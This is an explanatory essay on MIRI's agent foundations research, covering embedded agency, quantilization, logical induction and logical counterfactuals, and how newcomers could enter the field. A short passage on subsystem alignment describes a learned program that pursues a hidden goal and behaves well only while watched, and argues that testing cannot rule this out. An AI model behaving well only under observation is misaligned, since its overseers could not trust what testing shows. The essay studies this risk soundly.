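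The obvious fixes have their own problems. If the agent allows for the chance that a cosmic ray will hit its circuits and change its choice, it may conclude that it would take the other option only if it had gone mad, which is a poor reason to avoid that option. If it instead picks at random now and then to see what happens, it can learn the wrong lesson. A would-be security guard who steals once, unpredictably, may get away with it and conclude that stealing pays, but an interviewer who can read the guard's character will not hire someone who steals as a matter of policy.

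Any logician can test a proposed agent by checking whether it takes the ten-dollar bill, but passing the test is not the goal. Demski and Garrabrant don't expect real machines to choose the smaller bill. They use the example to show that nobody can say what an agent is doing when it considers an action it won't take. Readers get an excellent explanation of why choice is confusing, but they aren't told what would resolve the confusion.

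The same chapter has a card game with easier arithmetic. Alice draws a card that is high or low with equal chance, and may show it to Bob. Bob, who reasons well and has an incentive to be honest, states his probability $p$ that the card is high, and Alice loses $p^2$ dollars. If her card is low, she loses nothing by showing it. But if she always shows low cards, Bob will know that a hidden card is high, and she will lose a dollar whenever she draws a high card, or 50 cents on average. If she never shows her card, Bob says one half every time and she loses 25 cents. Under updateless decision theory, Alice should hide even a low card, because she would have committed to that before the draw. The theory works when the earlier Alice could foresee every situation, which an agent smaller than its world can't do.

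### Embedded world-models: a map that the builders can read

Suppose someone has to map a road that is still being built, and the builders will look at the map and deliberately build a different route from the one it shows. More information would not help the mapmaker, because the map is part of the world it describes.

Players of rock-paper-scissors who can predict each other are in a similar position. Game theorists deal with this by having each player choose each move with probability one third, but they assume the players already know what the others are like. Demski and Garrabrant want agents that learn about each other. If each agent learns by simulating the other, each simulation contains another and none of them finishes.

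In 2015 Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano found a way around this problem using reflective oracles. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will do, including questions no program could answer. A reflective oracle also answers questions about machines that consult it, and gives a random answer when a definite answer would produce a paradox. Researchers used reflective oracles to solve the "grain of truth" problem, the problem of finding starting beliefs that give nonzero probability to what the other players will actually do.

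This is a good example of what a newcomer might hope to find, because somebody stated a definite requirement and somebody else met it. Agents with reflective oracles need unlimited computing power, so a natural next task is to find out how much of the result holds without it. Other parts of the chapter offer much less to work with. Emmy will need models that contain tables and chairs as well as models that contain atoms, and must switch between them when they conflict. Demski and Garrabrant explain why standard probability theory describes this poorly, but not what a good account would have to achieve.

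### Robust delegation: how hard to optimise

Emmy may want to build a smarter helper or become smarter herself. Either way, an agent more capable than she is now will pursue her goals as she stated them. If she stated them slightly wrong, a powerful optimiser will find the cases where the error is largest.

Quantilization, which Jessica Taylor proposed, is a partial remedy with a guarantee. Suppose there is a source of actions that people trust, such as the things a careful human might do. On average over these actions, the stated goal overrates an action by at most $c$. The helper throws out all but the best-looking fraction $f$ and picks at random from what remains. In the worst case all of the error sits in that fraction, so the expected overestimate is at most:

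$$\frac{c}{f}$$

If $c$ is 0.1 points and the helper picks from the top 10 per cent, it overrates its choice by at most one point on average. If it picks from the top 1 per cent, the limit rises to ten points, so a more ambitious helper is less safe by a known amount.

The chapter then lists what is missing. Nobody has said where the trusted source comes from or how to estimate $c$, and a quantilizer has no particular reason to build successors that hold back in the same way. A mathematician could start on the last problem by looking for conditions under which a quantilizer would choose to build another quantilizer. On the wider topic, Demski and Garrabrant offer a warning rather than a starting point. They write that a successor may be malicious and that "we don't even know what it means not to be".

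### Subsystem alignment: a program that prints ones

A search over many possible programs may find one that pursues a goal of its own and behaves well only while somebody is watching. Demski and Garrabrant simplify this to a program that must print 1 forever, where printing a 0 even once is a catastrophe. Nobody can read the code, so the only evidence is the output.

Some programs of a given length $L$ print 1 for a long time and then print 0. To be certain that a program of this length will never print 0, an observer has to wait for more ones than any of these programs prints before its first 0. That number is a version of the Busy Beaver function, which grows faster than any function a computer can calculate. The standard version counts the most steps a simple machine can take before it stops. Its value is 47,176,870 for machines with five internal states, and for six states it is already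 far too large to write out in ordinary digits.

Averaging over all the programs doesn't help, because there are only exponentially many of them, and dividing such a function by an exponential barely reduces it. Limiting how much computing the programs may do doesn't help either, because a slightly longer program can still delay its first 0 until much later.

The argument proves that no amount of testing can, by itself, guarantee that an arbitrary program is safe. It is less useful as a starting point for research. The open problem that follows is to build a powerful search that does not produce hostile optimisers, but Demski and Garrabrant say that "optimization" and "search" are both ambiguous, so a newcomer would have to define them before trying to solve the problem.

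### What readers made of it

Many LessWrong readers were delighted by "Embedded Agency". One wrote that this was "the first time I felt I understood MIRI's research", and another that it was the first writing on alignment that seemed to ask the right questions. A third called it the friendliest existing explanation of the agenda. However, people who enjoy a text are more likely to comment on it. These readers also described how well they understood the questions, and none mentioned starting work on one.

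Others got stuck near the beginning. One didn't see why being part of the world should rule out ordinary probabilistic reasoning, since a hypothesis can be useful without being perfect. Another objected that Hutter had already proposed computable versions of AIXI, and that the authors were confusing mathematical definitions with practical limits. A third asked whether the idea was related to embodied cognition, the view in philosophy of mind that the kind of body a thinker has shapes its thinking. One person replied that an embedded agent need not have a robot body, and that MIRI had earlier used the term "naturalized agency", which computer scientists kept asking it to explain.

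A reader also asked how much of the alignment problem embedded agency covered and what the other large parts were. Garrabrant replied, "That is what I am trying to figure out." He compared most alignment research to engineering, in which people make a plan, see what is wrong with it and fix it. He saw his own work as more like science, in which people build understanding until the problem seems easier.

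Garrabrant retold a story from Evan Hubinger, whom he had once asked how a group of very simple robots could explore any maze. Hubinger proposed solutions and looked for mazes that defeated them. Garrabrant's way was to prove everything he could about the robots until a solution emerged. Hubinger could count each failed proposal as a step, while someone working Garrabrant's way accumulates true statements and has to trust that they will lead to a solution. Garrabrant thought the story didn't quite capture his approach, but said he couldn't describe it better.

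### The Fixed Point Exercises

People often asked Garrabrant which mathematics to study, and one of his answers was to learn enough to understand all the fixed point theorems. In November 2018 he published three sets of exercises for this purpose, which a beginner could finish.

A fixed point of a function is an input that the function returns unchanged. One early exercise asks for a proof that every continuous function $f$ from the interval $[0,1]$ to itself has a fixed point. (A function is continuous, roughly, if one can draw its graph without lifting the pen.) Let $g(x) = f(x) - x$. The values of $f$ lie between 0 and 1, so:

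$$g(0) = f(0) \geq 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad g(1) = f(1) - 1 \leq 0$$

The previous exercise showed that a continuous function that starts at or above zero and ends at or below it must equal zero somewhere in between. Applied to $f(x) - x$, this gives a point where $f(x) = x$. This exercise then asks why the claim fails if the interval has no end points. The function $f(x) = x/2$ is a counterexample, because its only fixed point is 0, which is no longer in the interval.

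The example of the road builders shows how this applies to agents. Suppose the map gives a probability $p$ that the road will turn left, and the builders then turn left with probability $f(p)$. A fixed point of $f$ is a forecast that is still right after the builders have read it. If they turn left with probability $1 - p$, a forecast of one half works. If they turn left whenever $p$ is below one half and right otherwise, then $f$ jumps at one half, the theorem doesn't apply and every forecast is wrong. The later exercises in the set lead up to Kakutani's theorem, which handles such jumps by allowing a range of values there. MIRI's researchers used that theorem to construct reflective oracles.

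Readers posted their proofs in the comments, behind spoiler tags, and other readers checked them. When one reader learned of a gap in their proof, they agreed that it broke the proof and later posted a fixed version. Few other activities in the field gave a newcomer such a clear verdict from strangers. But Garrabrant admitted that the exercises "aren't directly connected to AI safety", and one solver who was grateful for them doubted that they were much use for alignment.

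The comments also give a rough estimate of how long it takes to catch up. One reader asked how long a decent programmer with basic algebra and two free hours a day would need before reading a technical MIRI paper. Another said they had been in that position at the start of the year and could now work through the logical induction paper.

### Private results

That same month, only weeks after the friendliest introduction to the field appeared, MIRI, the field's main producer of research, stopped sharing most of its new work. Soares (2018) explained in *2018 update our new research directions* that results would stay inside MIRI unless someone explicitly decided to release them. The policy applied to MIRI's research overall, according to MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019).

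One of Soares's reasons was the danger that a theory of how to point an optimiser at a goal might also help people build stronger optimisers, and nobody can tell in advance which ideas will do that. He also reports that researchers shied away from ideas they might have to keep secret, and thought more freely when everyone in the room had agreed to keep the discussion private.

His other reason was that outsiders weren't getting much from the public work anyway. He kept meeting people who had read MIRI's papers, tried to infer the motivation behind them and deeply misunderstood it. He took some of the blame, saying the papers he wrote for academic publication did "a pretty bad job" of explaining what he had been confused about and how the result made him less confused. He compared MIRI's current thinking to Michael Faraday's laboratory notebooks, which most physicists could safely ignore until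 James Clerk Maxwell condensed them into equations.

The comparison is less comforting for a newcomer, since Maxwell could write his equations because he had read Faraday. Soares acknowledged that MIRI would find it harder to attract and evaluate recruits, and would get less useful feedback from visitors and from researchers elsewhere. He planned to work on the recruitment problem but expected to bear the full loss of feedback.

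Soares mentioned that he had stumbled on a solution to the original version of the tiling agents problem, the problem of how an agent can trust successors that reason as it does. He said a paper would be out soon, "or, at least, eventually". Readers working on the problem in 2019 therefore knew that a solution existed but couldn't see it. The August 2020 update of *Embedded Agency* still cites a 2013 draft on the problem, but not Soares's solution.

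Some research in the field remained public. MIRI directed newcomers to the exercises, the research guide and some recent public work on embedded agency, which it described as small compared with two forthcoming papers. One of these was Soares's. The other, by Hubinger, Garrabrant and three colleagues, came out in 2019 as *Risks from Learned Optimization*. When Hubinger joined MIRI, he announced that his research would remain public by default. Outsiders could still read a good deal of the research, but not all of it, and they could not tell how far behind the private work they were.

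### "What are my questions in this field?"

In 2019 MIRI also released the *Alignment Research Field Guide*, which advises outside groups on doing research independently of MIRI. It was written for groups called MIRIx, which wanted to work on open problems and whose basic expenses MIRI was already covering. MIRI named groups in Irvine, Seattle and Vancouver among those that were starting up or becoming more active. MIRI did not want its own researchers to be the only people working on the alignment problem, which the guide compares to a solid iron cube a metre wide. A hundred and fifty people would be strong enough to lift the cube, but only about ten can get a grip on it.

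The procedure in the guide takes an afternoon:

1. Write down what you don't know how to do or feel confused about. If nothing comes to mind, assume that you can solve the whole problem and describe the solution until you get stuck.
2. Pick the question that seems most interesting.
3. Write down everything that might be relevant, true or not, then rework it until each claim is "definitely either true or false".
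4. Look for the simplest case that still confuses you and try to work it out.
5. If you reach a mathematical result, or even a precise mathematical question, write it up properly.

In groups, one person tries to convey an idea while another restates it, takes notes as formally as possible and asks questions. They hold off on criticism until the idea is clear. MIRI recommends spending less than half of the meetings on existing material, and ideally less than a third.

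This was almost the reverse of what Soares had recommended a few years earlier, which was to study, find an open problem and solve it. MIRI now told readers to ask "What are my questions in this field?" rather than what the field's open questions were. It argued that people who judge themselves by outside measures will find it very hard to make real progress, whereas they can notice at once whether they understand something better than they did an hour ago.

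The third step is the most valuable, because turning a vague worry into a claim that is true or false is a skill people can practise on anything. A sense of growing understanding is a much weaker measure of progress, because people also feel it when they are wrong. A sceptical partner will catch some mistakes, but two beginners can easily agree on a question that experts answered years ago or that has no bearing on AI. The guide lists "How the hell does progress even get made?" last among its closing questions for readers.

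### Later explainers and ways in

Newcomers in 2022 still found the reasons for the research hard to piece together. *Why Agent Foundations?* describes someone who looks for an explanation and finds fragments scattered over many posts, plus a single post that answers entirely in metaphor. Wentworth's own explanation adds a test for success, which the earlier introductions lacked. He is looking for what he calls the "True Name" of a concept, a mathematical definition that holds up however hard someone optimises against it, as mutual information does for leaked signals. The test is to show, by proof and by experiment, that whatever fits a candidate definition also has the other properties people expect of the concept. A candidate definition of "goal", for example, should fit many different systems that people already think of as having goals.

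A newcomer can apply this test independently to their own definition, though someone still has to decide which properties to expect. One reader reported that the post "motivated me to actually go out and do agent foundations". None of the commenters on *Embedded Agency* quoted above reported a similar effect.

Soares's guide recommends Altair's *An Intuitive Explanation of Solomonoff Induction* as background for naturalized induction. Altair later published his own research agenda, in 2023. His small research group, Dovetail, has since run a fellowship in agent foundations, and its fellows presented their work in public talks in early 2025. Fellows have a more experienced person who knows what they are working on, which the reading lists could not provide.

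In 2026 the other openings were mostly short meetings, such as the Agent Foundations conference at Carnegie Mellon and the American Institute of Mathematics workshop. The workshop, where participants contribute the open problems, comes closest to Soares's old advice to find a problem and solve it. The important difference is that the people who posed the problem also attend the workshop.

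## Turning a vague question into a well-posed problem

Talking to the people who posed a problem helps a newcomer only if those people know what they are asking. In 2014, Soares and Fallenstein asked for a "satisfactory" treatment of logical uncertainty and logical counterfactuals, but could not say what would count as satisfactory. Within two years, researchers at MIRI had an exact criterion for a large part of logical uncertainty and an algorithm that met it. Logical counterfactuals proved much harder to define precisely.

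### What to believe before the proof

Mathematicians often have evidence for a claim long before anyone can prove it. Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie within a fixed distance of each other. His result seems to support the twin prime conjecture, that infinitely many pairs differ by exactly 2, but ordinary probability theory gives no way to calculate how much more confident it should have made people. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) explains why, using a digit of pi as an example.

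Let $\phi$ be the claim that the 87,653rd decimal digit of pi is a 7, and suppose that it is true. In logic, "if A then B" holds whenever B is true, so $1+1=2$ implies $\phi$. Probability theory has a rule for implications:

$$\text{if } A \Rightarrow B, \text{ then } P(A) \leq P(B)$$

A perfect probabilistic reasoner must therefore be at least as sure of $\phi$ as of $1+1=2$, even if it hasn't calculated any digits. The statistician I. J. Good had noticed this difficulty by 1950. The informal question is what probability a reasoner should give to a claim that it could settle by thinking but hasn't yet had time to.

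### Listing what a good answer would do

The obstacle, as Garrabrant and colleagues put it, was that "it's not clear what would count as a satisfactory solution". Researchers in this position often list desiderata, the properties a good solution should have, and look for patterns and conflicts among them. *Logical Induction* lists seventeen, many of them from philosophers and logicians who had no interest in AI alignment.

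Some requirements for a reasoner's probabilities are easy to agree with. A program can't output both 0 and 1 on the input 7, so the reasoner's probabilities for the two outputs should add up to at most 1, even if nobody has time to run the program. A reasoner with no quick way to work out a distant digit of pi should give each of the ten possibilities about 10 per cent. A reasoner shouldn't be certain of anything it can't prove. If it checks more and more cases of a universal claim ("every number has this property") and they all hold, its confidence in the claim should approach certainty.

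Writing these properties down exactly shows that some of them are easy to satisfy. One is that the reasoner's beliefs should become perfectly consistent if it thinks forever. A reasoner can meet this requirement by giving a claim any probability until a proof turns up and then correcting itself, which is useless to anyone who wants an estimate before the proof. Another is calibration, which means that about 80 per cent of the claims given a probability of 80 per cent are true. A forecaster can cheat if too many of her claims in that group turn out false, because she can bring the average back up by saying "80 per cent" about things she is sure are true.

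Other desiderata are open to dispute. Many logicians want a reasoner who knows something to know that she knows it, but it is unclear where this chain should stop. We also can't tell from a list of desiderata whether it is complete. The list is still useful because a precise desideratum gives people something to prove or refute.

### A proof that some wishes conflict

In 2013, Marcus Hutter and colleagues published a prior, a set of starting probabilities for logical sentences. It was consistent, avoided unfounded certainty, and became certain of universal claims as confirming cases accumulated. The same year, Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved that no computer can approximate it. The 2014 agenda mentions this result in only half a sentence, but it is a good example of what someone could contribute before anyone had a criterion for success.

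A short argument shows where the conflict lies. Suppose that a program produces a series of estimates $P_1(\psi), P_2(\psi), \dots$ for each sentence $\psi$, and that these settle down to a final probability $P(\psi)$. Suppose also that the final probabilities are consistent, and that they equal 1 for every true claim of the form "all numbers pass this test", where a computer can run the test on any one number. A standard technique in logic for making sentences refer to themselves then gives a sentence $\psi$ with this meaning:

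$$\psi: \quad \text{for every } k \text{ there is some } m > k \text{ with } P_m(\psi) < \tfrac{1}{k}$$

In words, $\psi$ means "the estimates of my own probability come as close to zero as you like".

1. Suppose that $P(\psi)$ is greater than zero. The estimates then eventually stay above some positive level, so $\psi$ is false. In particular, there is some $k$ for which every later estimate is at least $1/k$.
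2. That is a true claim about all numbers $m > k$, and a computer can test each one, so its final probability is 1. It contradicts $\psi$, so $P(\psi)$ must be 0, which is not what step 1 supposed.
3. So $P(\psi)$ is 0. But the estimates then do approach zero, which makes $\psi$ true.

The reasoner has become certain that a true sentence is false. Anyone who wants a computable method has to give something up, and Garrabrant and colleagues later accepted a reasoner that never becomes certain of true universal claims that its axioms can't prove.

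### Two algorithms that did not combine

By the spring of 2016, there were two partial solutions. Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016), in *Inductive Coherence*, dealt with relations between claims. Suppose that a fast program lists sentences in groups of three, and that exactly one sentence in each group is provably true. The proofs may get longer so quickly that nobody can keep up with them. The reasoner must notice the pattern anyway, so its estimates for the $n$th group at stage $n$ have to satisfy:

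$$\lim_{n\to\infty} \big[ M_n(\phi_n) + M_n(\psi_n) + M_n(\chi_n) \big] = 1$$

This condition also requires the reasoner to learn to trust any list of theorems that a fast program can produce, however long their proofs are. If two of the three sentences are always plain contradictions, the third must be a theorem, and its probability must approach 1.

The algorithm that meets the condition draws programs at random and treats the output of each as a list of claims. It accepts each program's claims in turn unless it finds a contradiction in the time available. The probability of a sentence is the chance that it ends up among the accepted claims.

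But the condition does not determine the probabilities for a distant digit of pi. The probabilities of the ten possible values must add up to 1, but a reasoner could give 91 per cent to 7 and 1 per cent to each of the others. Garrabrant and colleagues admitted that they had no reason to expect 10 per cent for each digit.

Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and five colleagues had already published another algorithm that did give the right answer here, in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test*. Given a list of yes-or-no questions whose answers look like tosses of a biased coin, it learns the bias. The test is named after Benford's law, under which about 30 per cent of the numbers in many collections begin with a 1. In April 2016, the researchers did not know how to reconcile the two frameworks. They had an exact definition and a working algorithm for each of two desired properties, but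 no idea what a full solution would look like.

### The criterion: prices that nobody can beat

Five months later, Garrabrant and colleagues had a single condition that implies both properties. It builds on an argument from the 1920s and 1930s, when Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti defended the laws of probability by showing that anyone who breaks them will accept a "Dutch book", a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. This standard is too strict for a limited reasoner, because a bookmaker who knows one logical fact that the reasoner doesn't can always win. The philosophers Ian Hacking, in 1967, and Ellery Eells, in 1990, called for a weaker version. The new condition provides one by limiting how long the bookmaker can think.

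The reasoner runs a market. On each day $n$, it posts a price $P_n(\phi)$ between 0 and 1 dollar for every sentence $\phi$, and it must buy or sell at that price. A share in $\phi$ is worth a dollar if $\phi$ is true and nothing otherwise, so the price serves as the reasoner's probability. A slow theorem-proving process publishes a growing set of proved sentences, $D_n$. A *trader* is a strategy for placing orders each day. It is *efficiently computable* if the time it takes to choose its day-$n$ orders grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$.

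The value of a trader's shares depends on which sentences are true, and most of them are still undecided. The definition therefore considers every "world" $W$, meaning every way of marking sentences true or false that obeys the basic rules of "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with everything proved so far. Let $T_i$ be the trader's orders on day $i$, including the cash paid or received. The possible values of its holdings over time form the set:

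$$\Big\{\, W\Big(\sum_{i \leq n} T_i\Big) \;:\; n \geq 1, \; W \text{ agrees with } D_n \Big\}$$

A trader *exploits* the market if its possible losses are limited but its possible gains are not. The *logical induction criterion* is that no efficiently computable trader exploits the market. A reasoner that meets this criterion is a *logical inductor*.

Suppose the reasoner prices "$1+1=2$" at 50 cents every day, and a proof appears on day 10. A trader buys one share a day. After nine days it has spent $4.50 on shares not yet proved to be worth anything, and that is the most it could lose at any point. From day 10 each share is worth a dollar. By day 100 the trader is $50 ahead and its profit keeps growing, so the market fails the criterion.

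A trader can also make money without knowing which sentences are true. Suppose the axioms prove "$\phi$ or $\psi$" but neither one alone. A trader that buys ten shares of $\phi$ at 20 cents and ten of $\psi$ at 30 cents has spent $5 on a portfolio worth at least $10 in every remaining world. But a trader that profits on each round of trades and then stakes ten times as much on the next doesn't count as exploiting the market, because there is no limit to its possible losses.

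To make this possible, Garrabrant and colleagues also require a trader's orders to vary continuously with the prices. Suppose a sentence means "my price today is below 50 cents". At 40 cents it is true, so everyone should buy, and at 60 cents it is false, so everyone should sell. A trader that switches abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents will be doing one or the other at every price. If its orders change continuously instead, there must be a price in between at which it does neither, by the same kind of argument as in Garrabrant's fixed point exercises.

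The algorithm lists all the efficient traders, takes account of more of them each day, and gives each one a budget. It merges their orders into those of one combined trader and looks for prices at which that trader makes almost no profit that day. If any single trader could exploit the market, the combined trader could too, and the prices prevent that. This proves that a computable logical inductor exists, and any competent mathematician can check the proof.

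### A distant digit of pi

A list of questions that get hard very quickly illustrates why the criterion leads to 10 per cent. On day $n$, the question is whether a certain digit of pi is a 7, and the Ackermann function gives the digit's position. The questions for the first three days concern the 3rd, 7th and 61st digits. On day 4, the position is too large to write out.

Suppose that the reasoner keeps coming back to a price of 5 cents for these claims. A trader can buy a share at that price, wait until the theorem-proving process works out the digit, and then buy another. If one digit in ten is a 7, a hundred shares cost $5 and pay out about $10. The trader never holds more than one undecided share, so its possible losses stay limited while its profit grows without end. If the price keeps returning to 15 cents, the trader sells instead and again makes about 5 cents a share. No efficient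 trader can exploit a logical inductor, so neither of these things can go on forever:

$$\lim_{n\to\infty} P_n(\text{"the digit for day } n \text{ is a 7"}) = \tfrac{1}{10}$$

The argument assumes that these digits are hard to predict, meaning that no efficient rule, even one that uses the market prices, can pick out an infinite subset of them in which the frequency of 7s differs from one in ten. If there were such a rule, a trader could exploit it, and the reasoner would have to learn it.

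The guarantee applies to the list in the long run and puts no limit on any particular day's price. The trader in the argument may have to wait longer than the age of the universe between purchases, and the definition sets no deadline for its profits. The algorithm could run for a year and then price one of these digits at 63 cents without violating the theorem.

Better engineering can't fully remove this weakness. Suppose a computable rule could give, for any theorem and any level below a dollar, such as 99 cents, a day after which the theorem's price would stay above that level. One could then find out whether any sentence is provable by searching for a proof while also checking for a price that is still too low after the day given by the rule. The price of an unprovable sentence settles somewhere below a dollar, so one of the two searches must succeed. But Turing and Church showed in 1936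 that no general procedure can decide whether a sentence is provable.

Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". They compare it to Solomonoff's ideal learner, which nobody can run but which many practical prediction methods resemble. They aimed only for computability and resistance to traders, and ten of the other desiderata turned out to follow. This is how some of the seventeen fared:

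| Desideratum | Does the 2016 algorithm meet it? |
|---|---|
| A computer can carry out the method | Yes, by design |
| No efficient trader can exploit the reasoner | Yes, by design |
| Beliefs are consistent in the limit | Yes, it follows |
| Probabilities of related claims fit together before there is a proof | Yes, it follows, but only in the long run |
| Unpredictable claims get the right frequency | Yes, it follows, but only in the long run |
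| No lasting certainty without a proof | Yes, it follows |
| The reasoner trusts its own future beliefs | Yes, it follows, in a carefully limited form |
| Confirming cases lead to certainty about universal claims | No, this conflicts with other desiderata |
| The method is fast enough to use | No |
| The reasoner can concentrate on a question that matters to a decision | No |
| A new theory gets credit for explaining old evidence | Only in a weak sense |
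| Sensible answers to "what if this falsehood were true?" | Unknown |

### Who took each step, and was the criterion the main one?

Much of the list of desiderata was in philosophy and logic journals, so anyone with library access could have compiled it. Proving Sawin and Demski's result required skill in logic, but no opinion about AI or permission from MIRI. Sawin was a doctoral student in mathematics at the time.

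The partial algorithms came from people loosely connected to MIRI as well as those central to it. In *Inductive Coherence*, Garrabrant lists both MIRI and the University of California, Los Angeles, as affiliations, and Demski lists the University of Southern California. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, a short version of the 2016 paper, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) thank attendees of MIRI's summer fellows programme and of two local groups, including the MIRIx group in Los Angeles. The five people who published the criterion itself all listed MIRI as their affiliation.

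So newcomers could join before the criterion existed, but most of those we know by name could talk to someone already working on the problem. A newcomer who had only the 2014 agenda could have proved that two desiderata conflict, and everyone would have had to accept the proof. It would have been much harder for them to tell whether a new algorithm that met one desideratum led towards the solution. Even the people who built the two partial algorithms couldn't tell that in April 2016.

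Choosing the criterion was arguably the main achievement. Researchers had been treating each desideratum as a separate target, and the criterion replaced most of them with one. It also made the problem accessible to outsiders, who can now ask which properties still hold if the traders get less computing time, or how a logical inductor's running time affects how quickly its prices settle. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest the second question as a source of open problems.

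But the basic idea of a weaker Dutch book argument was almost fifty years old. Hacking and Eells had asked for one, and in 2013 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson had argued that any account of logical uncertainty must consider how much computation a problem takes. The remaining difficulty was to find a version that some algorithm could satisfy. It is easy to ask for something no computer can approximate, and Hutter's prior is an example. The construction of the algorithm also shaped the details of the criterion. Orders have to vary continuously because otherwise the algorithm could not find prices, and Garrabrant and colleagues chose their definition of "efficient" partly because it was mathematically convenient. The criterion and the algorithm seem to have been developed together, as RESI's founders say definitions and constructions were in cryptography. A newcomer who settled the criterion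 before looking for an algorithm might well have chosen a criterion that no algorithm could satisfy.

The same people chose the criterion and met it, so the theorem can't show that they chose well. Their evidence is that many independently proposed properties follow from it, and they conclude only that it captures "a portion" of good reasoning. Later work supports that caution. In 2022, Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center published *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence*, on how mathematicians estimate a quantity by assuming that its parts are unrelated until someone points out a connection. They wanted a method that revises an estimate in response to particular arguments. A market that improves over an endless series of days doesn't do that. For this part of logical uncertainty, they listed the properties a method should have, reported that no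 existing candidate had them all, and left open whether a good one exists.

### A universe in a few lines of code

Logical counterfactuals look simpler at first. Soares introduces the problem in his research guide with a program for a tiny universe. It contains an agent that can take action One, Two or Three, and the outcome is Lo, Med or Hi. The agent prefers Hi to Med and Med to Lo. It has a model of what each action leads to, and the model is partly wrong:

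| Action | Outcome in the agent's model | Outcome in the universe |
|---|---|---|
| One | Lo | Lo |
| Two | Hi | Med |
| Three | Med | Hi |

When the program runs, the agent looks up Hi in its model, finds action Two and outputs it. The universe looks up Two in its own table and returns Med. The task is to name the best action that was available to the agent, given the complete code and unlimited time to study it.

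This agent is a fixed piece of code inside another fixed piece of code, and it outputs Two every time. Three seems the obvious answer because the universe's table pairs it with Hi, but no run of this program has the agent choosing Three. "What if it had chosen Three?" therefore has to be a question about some other program, and Soares points out that nobody has said which one.

We could make the agent choose Three by correcting its model, so that it looks up Hi and finds Three, or by leaving the model alone and changing its goal, so that it looks up Med and finds Three. In this universe the difference doesn't matter, because the universe returns Hi either way. Now add an inspector who reads the agent's code and fines any agent that aims for Med. The agent with the corrected model gets Hi, while the agent with the changed goal gets Hi and a fine. The question of what the original agent would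 have received if it had chosen Three therefore has two answers, and the code doesn't determine which is correct.

Demski and Garrabrant explain why people still find the question easy. Someone reading the program from outside sees a universe with an agent-shaped hole, where a different agent could be placed. Drawing the edge of that hole is "most of the work", and the agent has to do it from inside the universe. The edge is especially hard to find if the universe contains copies of the agent. Soares and Fallenstein ask whether a program counts as a copy if it runs the same algorithm in another programming language, or does the same thing only 98 per cent of the time.

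### Spurious proofs

Letting the agent reason about its own code avoids the choice of an alternative program, but it can mislead the agent. The agent would try to prove what follows from each action and take the one with the best proven result. But the agent in Soares's universe never outputs Three, so in logic "if it outputs Three, the outcome is Lo" is just as true as "if it outputs Three, the outcome is Hi". Demski and Garrabrant's program took the five-dollar bill for the same reason, and they call its proof that the ten would bring nothing a *spurious proof*.

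That program treats the two bills differently, because it takes the ten only if it fails to find a proof. Demski and Garrabrant also consider a fairer version, which searches short proofs first and acts on the first complete comparison it finds. This agent takes the ten, since it is easy to prove that each bill is worth its face value. But suppose someone rewrites the universe in more complicated code with the same payouts. The straightforward proof gets longer, while the spurious one hardly changes because it doesn't work through the universe's code, so the agent now takes the five. An agent can therefore pass the test in one universe and fail it in another that behaves identically.

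Making the agent uncertain does not reliably fix this either. An agent that is 95 per cent sure it faces this choice can still go wrong in the same way when it reasons about the case where it does.

A partial remedy is called "playing chicken with the universe". The agent first looks for a proof that it will *not* take some action, and if it finds one, it takes that action immediately. Suppose there were a spurious proof that taking the ten brings nothing. There is also an easy proof that taking the ten brings ten, and together they prove that the agent doesn't take the ten. If the agent searched for long enough, it would find that combined proof and take the ten, so its logic would have proved something false. A sound logic never does that, so no such spurious proof is within the agent's reach.

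Soares credits Benson-Tilsen with showing that agents of this type need some such rule to avoid spurious proofs, but calls the result "somewhat unsatisfactory" as a solution. Updateless decision theory, which the rule belongs to, also has other problems. In an example by Vladimir Slepnev, an agent is powerful enough to work out what a predictor has already predicted about it. It treats the prediction as settled and makes the choice the predictor penalises. A weaker agent ends up better off because it can't do the calculation.

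### Why nobody can rank the proposals

Flaws in theories of counterfactuals are easy to find, and researchers have found many, but it's much harder to say which of two flawed theories is better. In one problem, two identical programs each choose to cooperate or defect, without any contact. If both cooperate, they get $2 each, and if both defect, they get $1 each. If only one defects, it gets $3 and the other gets nothing.

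Standard causal reasoning holds the other program's choice fixed, so defecting always brings a dollar more. Both programs therefore defect and get $1 each. A theory that accounts for the logical link between the programs treats them as choosing together, so both cooperate and get $2 each. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that causal reasoning misidentifies the best action. Many philosophers disagree. They accept that the cooperators end up richer, but say that neither program can affect the other, and that each cooperator would have got even more by defecting. The two sides agree on every fact about the programs but disagree about what would have happened, which a theory of counterfactuals is supposed to settle.

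Judging theories by how much money they earn is less neutral than it sounds, because someone has to choose the situations, and it is always possible to invent a universe where agents are fined for using whichever theory one dislikes. The inspector above does something similar. Ruling out unfair universes requires a definition of fairness, and a defender of causal reasoning may think that a game against one's own copy is unfair too. Researchers run games between programs, but the results can't settle which games should count.

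The goal in the agenda's Theory of Counterfactuals box is a procedure that always identifies the best available action. Checking whether a procedure does this requires knowing what each of the other actions would have led to, which already requires a theory of counterfactuals. Logical uncertainty doesn't have this problem, because someone can eventually calculate the digit of pi and see whose probability was more accurate. Nobody ever observes the result of an action the agent didn't take. Demski and Garrabrant point out that the agent lacks this feedback too. If it wrongly believes that an action is bad, it avoids the action and never discovers the mistake.

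They also consider whether there might be no correct counterfactuals, only ones that each agent invents for itself. They think this would still leave unexplained what people do when they decide, which works. Someone who imagines taking the $5 may come up with an absurd explanation, such as having gone blind, and still sensibly take the $10. A criterion that banned absurd suppositions would therefore rule out reasoning that works well in people.

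### Did the success carry over?

Soares and Fallenstein expected that a good theory of counterfactuals would require a theory of logical uncertainty. Logical induction let researchers see how far such a theory would help. In 1993, a mathematician asked what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false would have given a sensible answer about elliptic curves, which Wiles was studying. Now that the theorem has been proved, anything follows from assuming it is false, including $1=2$. Similarly, a logical inductor has to allow for the theorem being false before the proof arrives, and its beliefs about that case may well be reasonable. But Garrabrant and colleagues could not prove that they are, and after the proof arrives, the probability of the false case shrinks to zero. An agent that comes to know its own choice has the same problem when it reasons about the choices it rejects.

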